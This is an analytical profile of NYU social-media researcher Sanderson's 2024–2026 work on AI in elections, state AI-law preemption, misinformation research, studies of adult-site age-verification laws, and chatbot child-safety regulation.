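Downloading the ads and searching them by computer didn't work because the downloaded data left out the AI labels. Research assistants did most of the collecting, going through political ads in Meta's and Google's public libraries and looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created." *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) reported that the archive ended up with 71 examples. They included a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice, an attack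 ad with a deepfake and a voter pamphlet that a chatbot had reportedly helped draft. Many had already made national news. A Purdue University team that also counted ordinary users' posts found just under 500, going back to 2017.

Neither number measures how common AI was in the campaign, because content that was famous or honestly labeled was much easier to find than content that fooled people. Brennen and colleagues therefore rejected both the earlier alarm and the popular verdict that 2024 was the "AI election that wasn't." They asked for a yes-or-no field in ad data showing whether an advertiser had used AI. The field would cost little and would have saved the assistants months of work. But it would miss robocalls, ordinary posts and advertisers who didn't disclose their use of AI, and counting AI ads would not show whether they changed any votes.

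### The fight over state AI laws

Because Congress was passing little on AI, Sanderson looked to the states. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and the House passed the bill on May 22 (Hendrix 2025, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*). The Senate version required states to observe the moratorium to receive federal broadband money, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

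Brennen and Sanderson criticized the plan in *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, published in The Washington Post. They wrote that 41 states had enacted 107 pieces of AI legislation in 2024, with support from both parties. They also argued that states could try out ideas before Congress adopted them. Dozens of states had debated or passed laws against sharing intimate images without consent before Congress passed its own, the Take It Down Act, in 2025.

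The case for a single federal rule is serious. A company usually offers the same AI model nationwide, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who have no vote there. Complying with dozens of different laws is also harder for a start-up than for Google. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, observed that state legislators saw a chance to shape AI governance "for everyone else" as well as for their own citizens. Brennen and Sanderson conceded that uniform rules are easier for companies, that many state proposals were misguided and that overregulation could hurt American competitiveness.

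But the moratorium would have stopped state regulation without putting a federal rule in its place, and Brennen and Sanderson objected mainly to that. They did not want to leave regulation to the states alone. Their claim that states were making the "only meaningful effort" to protect Americans went too far, since federal laws on fraud and discrimination also apply when a company uses AI.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws*. The final bill did not include one. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so at the end of 2025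 states could still enforce theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sanderson's claims about AI in the 2024 election were fairly narrow. That fall, he, Tucker and Nagler wrote in the center's annual report that the hype about AI disrupting the election seemed "largely overblown". By March 2025, he and his co-authors said only that the worst predictions had not come true. They left open what AI's total effect was and whether it could persuade people better than older methods.

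Experiments published in December 2025 partly answered the question about persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk during the 2024 campaign with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video ads. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

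This weakens one of the Brookings essay's reasons for calm, that partisans had already made up their minds. But the study participants had agreed to a political conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. There is little evidence that campaigns managed this on a large scale in 2024.

Another question in the Brookings essay was whether personalized falsehoods would be more persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization affected persuasiveness less than how developers trained and instructed the models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

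The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at NYU, agreed that AI had not disrupted the 2024 election but expected larger effects in future ones. Before the 2026 midterms, the center's elections expert Lawrence Norden told Tech Policy Press that misinformation, including conspiracy theories supported by AI, had led to threats of violence against election officials. Counts of AI ads and persuasion experiments do not measure such threats.

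Chatbots could also mislead voters without anyone intending it, for example by giving the wrong registration date. Such mistakes would never appear in an archive of campaign ads, but researchers could find them in chat records if enough voters were willing to donate theirs.

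## Rethinking misinformation, age checks and leaving NYU, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 Sanderson had spent five years testing ways to counter false news, and most of them had disappointed. That August he and Brennen argued in Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025) that the field had misunderstood the problem from the start. They counted themselves among the researchers who had put "considerable energy" into measuring corrections.

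They criticized what they called the misinformation paradigm. People working within it assume that what matters most about a political claim is whether it is true, that false claims do harm mainly by persuading people, and that the remedy is to correct them. Journalists, academics and technology companies had worked this way for nearly a decade. Facebook alone reported spending $13 billion on safety and security over five years. Yet Americans seemed no better informed, trust in institutions had fallen further, and platforms were giving up on moderation.

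This is weak evidence of failure. Sanderson and Brennen admitted that things might have been worse without the work, and some corrections, such as Community Notes, reduce sharing. The pair had better arguments about how researchers define misinformation, how much of it people see and what it does to them.

### Definition, prevalence and cause

During an election, a war or an epidemic, people often have to decide what is false before all the facts are known. Platforms spent months moderating the claim that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory, which intelligence officials later considered credible. Sanderson had encountered the same difficulty in his *Nature* study, where the fact-checkers often disagreed. But this problem mainly affects disputed stories. Platforms can tell that a post with the wrong election date is false without a better definition of misinformation.

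The essay cites a study in *Science Advances* that put fake news at 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet, or about 43 seconds for someone who spends eight hours a day on media. Studies that count everything published by low-quality sites, or that look at a single platform, find roughly 5 to 10 percent. The highest estimate is more than 60 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on how misinformation is defined.

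The essay's other example is less careful. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll organization, published about 80,000 posts on Facebook from 2015 to 2017 and reached an estimated 126 million users. Sanderson and Brennen compared those posts with the more than 11 trillion posts from pages that Americans saw in roughly the same period. They were comparing the number of posts published with the number of times posts were viewed. If each of the 126 million users saw ten of the Russian posts, that would make 1.26 billion views, or about 0.01 percent of the total. That share is still tiny, but it is almost 16,000 times what their comparison suggests.

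Sanderson and Brennen noted that most exposure to false stories is among committed partisans who follow accounts they already agree with, so partisans' beliefs may lead them to the stories more often than the stories change their beliefs. The two concluded that online misinformation has limited effects, if any, on political attitudes and behavior.

Research on vaccines is the best reason to doubt that this holds outside politics. Jennifer Allen, an NYU professor who once worked at Facebook, studied vaccine-skeptical content on the platform during the pandemic. Her team estimated that without this content, 5 million more Americans would have been vaccinated and about 21,000 lives would have been saved, according to a Guardian story summarized in CSMAP's *In the Media*. Five million is about 2 percent of American adults, and a study of attitudes could easily miss a change that small, even though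 the number of deaths is substantial. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had to infer vaccinations from people's intentions, and then deaths from vaccinations.

Allen was also the first author of the study behind the 0.15 percent figure. Her two results are compatible because "vaccine-skeptical" is a wider category than "false." An accurate report of a rare death after a vaccination would pass a fact-check but could still discourage readers from getting vaccinated. Her work therefore supports Sanderson and Brennen's complaint that truth and falsity are too narrow a test, but it weakens their suggestion that what people see online rarely changes what they do.

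Nagler, one of the center's directors, was also more worried about AI. He told CNET in October 2026 that misinformation can be a small part of most people's media diet and still be useful to bad actors, who can use AI to work faster and translate their material. "We would be foolish not to worry about AI influencing this," he said.

### Falsehoods that don't need to persuade

The most original part of the essay is about lies that are not meant to convince anyone. During the 2024 campaign, Trump amplified a false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. Reporters debunked it at length. JD Vance, his running mate, then defended the claim by saying he was willing to "create stories" if that made the media pay attention to Americans' suffering. Sanderson and Brennen took this to mean that the claim was intended to keep immigration in the news and express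 disgust at it. On that reading, even an accurate, widely believed correction could help the speaker, because every article debunking the claim also drew attention to immigration.

They applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that much of the AI-generated content of 2024, such as a picture of Trump in a prison jumpsuit, fooled nobody and wasn't meant to. Tucker made a similar point to AFP in November 2026, saying that a video of a politician flying in a cape is "intended to break through the attention market."

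The explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure it. A remark like Vance's shows what a politician wanted, not whether immigration became more important to voters. Researchers could test that by asking people which issues matter most to them before and after such a claim spreads. Belief also matters to mobilization. A supporter who thinks the pets were eaten is probably angrier than one who takes the story as a joke, so correcting the facts may still help.

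### What they proposed instead

Sanderson and Brennen wanted more effort put into answering people's questions before false claims reach them. One such effort began in 2023, when a Brown University lab, a Spanish-language fact-checking site and a Miami communications agency set up a bilingual WhatsApp group for Hispanic communities in South Florida. Members asked questions such as how to get a mammogram with poor insurance, and others answered with material from a research team. Someone who gets useful help this way may trust the source later, and has less of the uncertainty that makes people vulnerable to health hoaxes.

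Their other main proposal was middleware, third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and lets them choose how to filter and rank what they see. Users could pick a feed that favors high-quality news outlets, for example, or one with a wider range of political views. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman had sued Meta to establish legal protection for such tools.

Middleware would mostly help people who want better information. According to the essay, the heaviest consumers of false news have sought it out, and many would presumably choose a feed with more of it. Developers would also need access to the platforms, which were cutting off researchers' access at the time. The essay includes no measured results for either proposal, though it notes that work of this kind had rarely attracted the funding or press coverage that went to tracking falsehoods.

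The timing was awkward because a House subcommittee had demanded documents from misinformation researchers and Elon Musk had sued a research group. Some people in the field concluded that they should defend its existing work against these attacks. Sanderson and Brennen thought this was a mistake, but they also did not want to break up the field. It had brought journalists, academics, funders and companies together around one problem unusually fast, and they hoped to keep that coalition and give it a broader problem to work on.

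### Age checks on adult websites

Sanderson had meanwhile been studying laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana's took effect on January 1, 2023, and covered sites with more than a third adult content. More than 20 states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site in the US, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from most of the other states with these laws. Its rival XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

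Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to find out how people reacted. Sanderson was the last of the five authors. The difficulty was that searches in Louisiana might have changed in 2023 without any law, and no single state was similar enough to serve as a comparison. The team therefore built a "synthetic" Louisiana, a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed Louisiana's closely during the previous year. For Pornhub, the mix was about 31 percent Alabama, 16 percent Oklahoma, 15 percent each Maryland and Illinois, and 13 percent Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. The estimated effect in week $t$ is

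$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j\,Y_{jt}$$

where $Y_{1t}$ is the level of searches in Louisiana, $Y_{jt}$ is the level in comparison state $j$ and $w_j$ is that state's weight. Searches for Pornhub fell about 35 points below the synthetic version on Google's scale, where 100 is a term's busiest week.

To include the states that acted later, the team used a more general version of the method. It estimates trends that the comparison states shared, works out how closely each adopting state had followed them before its law, and projects them forward. The results cover the three months after the laws took effect:

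| Search term | Average change, in points | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| "VPN" | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be somewhere else, which gets around a block on visitors from one state.

The team also pre-registered the study, recording its hypotheses and methods in advance so that it couldn't later pick whichever analysis gave the most appealing results. It departed from the plan by cutting a longer list of search terms to four, dropping one planned check, and ending data collection in October 2024 so that it could publish before a Supreme Court ruling. To test whether such choices mattered, the researchers ran 800 variations of the analysis for each term. The effect was in the predicted direction in at least 98 percent of the variations for every term except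 "VPN," where 81 percent matched. All the mismatches came from variations that measured the effect from the date a state passed its law instead of the date the law took effect.

The direction of these changes is more certain than the exact percentages. Another preprint of *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reported a 46.6 percent fall in searches for Pornhub and a 34.2 percent rise in searches for VPNs. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), has the same figures for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs as the table.

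### Did the laws work?

Sanderson judged the age-check laws more harshly on social media than in the paper. On Bluesky in March 2025, Sanderson (2025) asked whether the laws worked and answered "not really." He wrote on X that users "simply shift their habits," as Reason reported. In the paper, he and his co-authors had concluded that the laws probably reduced searches for adult content overall.

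The percentages are misleading because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos had 100 before a law, they would have 147 and 148 afterward. Pornhub would have lost 153 searches and XVideos would have gained only 48, so fewer than a third of the lost searches would have moved to XVideos. The total for the two sites would have fallen by about a quarter. But the two sites make up only about 40 percent of the market, and some users may have gone elsewhere.

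Others kept using Pornhub through a VPN. Google Trends assigns searches to states by internet address, so it can't properly track VPN users. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) instead used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people whose real locations were known. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved from complying sites to noncomplying ones, and only 10 disappeared.

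A cut of about 10 percent is much closer to Sanderson's "not really" than to the fall in searches. The explanation also changes. Most of the activity continued because half of it was on sites that ignored the laws and because VPNs got around them, while switching between sites mattered less. The panel missed private browsing, which people may well use for such sites, and included only adults.

That last limit matters most, because the laws are meant to protect children. Google's data are anonymous and combine all ages. If minors made a tenth of the searches for Pornhub, the total could fall by 51 percent whether all of them stopped or none did. The study therefore can't show whether Sanderson was right when he wrote in August 2025 that the shift from compliant to noncompliant sites "pushes kids towards less regulated corners of the internet." Brown and his co-authors suggest that their results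 for people aged 18 to 24 are a useful guide to teenagers, which is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect.

The Supreme Court settled the main constitutional question in June 2025, when it upheld Texas's law. Courts had struck down earlier federal laws meant to keep minors away from online pornography, largely because those laws also burdened adults' right to lawful speech. This time the majority applied "intermediate scrutiny," which is more lenient than the strictest test used in free-speech cases. The majority held that the law served an important government interest and that checking ages was substantially related to that interest, according to Mashable.

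George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, argued that laws so easy to evade should fail even this test. He calculated that if adults' rights and harm to minors count equally, a law would have to deter minors at more than 25 times the rate it deters adults. He found that searches for "VPN" jumped 47 percent in the first week and stayed high for about 20 weeks. The 25-to-1 ratio comes from his own economic reading of the test, and the court did not require one.

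### Children and chatbots

In September 2025 Sanderson and Brennen published *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* in Tech Policy Press. Most state age assurance laws apply when a third or more of a site's content is pornographic, but a chatbot has no fixed body of content to measure because it writes each reply on request. The same product might help one teenager with algebra and have a sexual conversation with another. Reuters had recently reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with minors.

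Sanderson and Brennen saw three ways to regulate such products, all flawed. Companies could offer a separate chatbot for under-18s, but children who thought it inferior might go elsewhere. They could filter one chatbot's replies according to the user's verified age, but no filter catches everything, especially when users try to get around it. Or regulators could require companies to test their models, publish the results and show how they reduce foreseeable risks. This approach suits chatbots best because it doesn't depend on a fixed library of content, but Sanderson and Brennen thought it was still vague and hard to enforce.

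Their main fear, drawn from the adult-website research, was that strict rules might drive children to foreign chatbots, or to freely available models that run on their own computers with few safeguards. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one pornographic site is a close substitute for another, while running a model at home takes some skill and a decent computer. A foreign chatbot that works in any browser is the more realistic worry. They expected lawmakers to end up combining parental controls, company safeguards and age checks, and remained skeptical because of the harm to privacy and free speech.

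On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the effects of AI chatbots on children and teenagers, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. A document about age verification on the FTC's website lists Sanderson and Brennen's article among its readings.

In October, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, the first state law written specifically for companion chatbots. According to Xident, an age-check vendor, the law requires operators to remind users periodically that they are talking to a bot and to prompt minors to take breaks. Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a stricter bill that Sanderson and Brennen had discussed in their article, because he thought it might end up banning minors from chatbots altogether.

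By August 2026, California also had a proposal, SB 1119, for stricter age checks, annual risk assessments and independent audits, according to Persona (2026), another company that sells age checks. The proposal is close to the risk-based regulation that Sanderson and Brennen had outlined, but it adds age checks. In Congress, the proposed GUARD Act would require companies to use a "reasonable age verification process," according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*.

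### Leaving NYU

On September 8, 2025, Sanderson shared the chatbot article on Bluesky as "My last piece while at NYU." He gave no reason for leaving and didn't mention a new job. Later that month he discussed age checks on a podcast from the Center for Democracy & Technology. In November, his Bluesky profile still listed him as the NYU center's executive director.

His NYU work continued to appear. A journal published the guide to web scraping that fall, and the age-verification study followed in January 2026. That month, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) also thanked him as an outside reviewer, listing the reviewers without their employers.

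The public record doesn't show where he went next or who succeeded him. His page on the Center for Social Media and Politics website still lists his publications but gives no job title. The center has since become the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics. CSMAP's announcement, *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics*, attributes the change to the growing share of its research that was no longer mainly about social media. It mentions neither Sanderson nor a new executive director.
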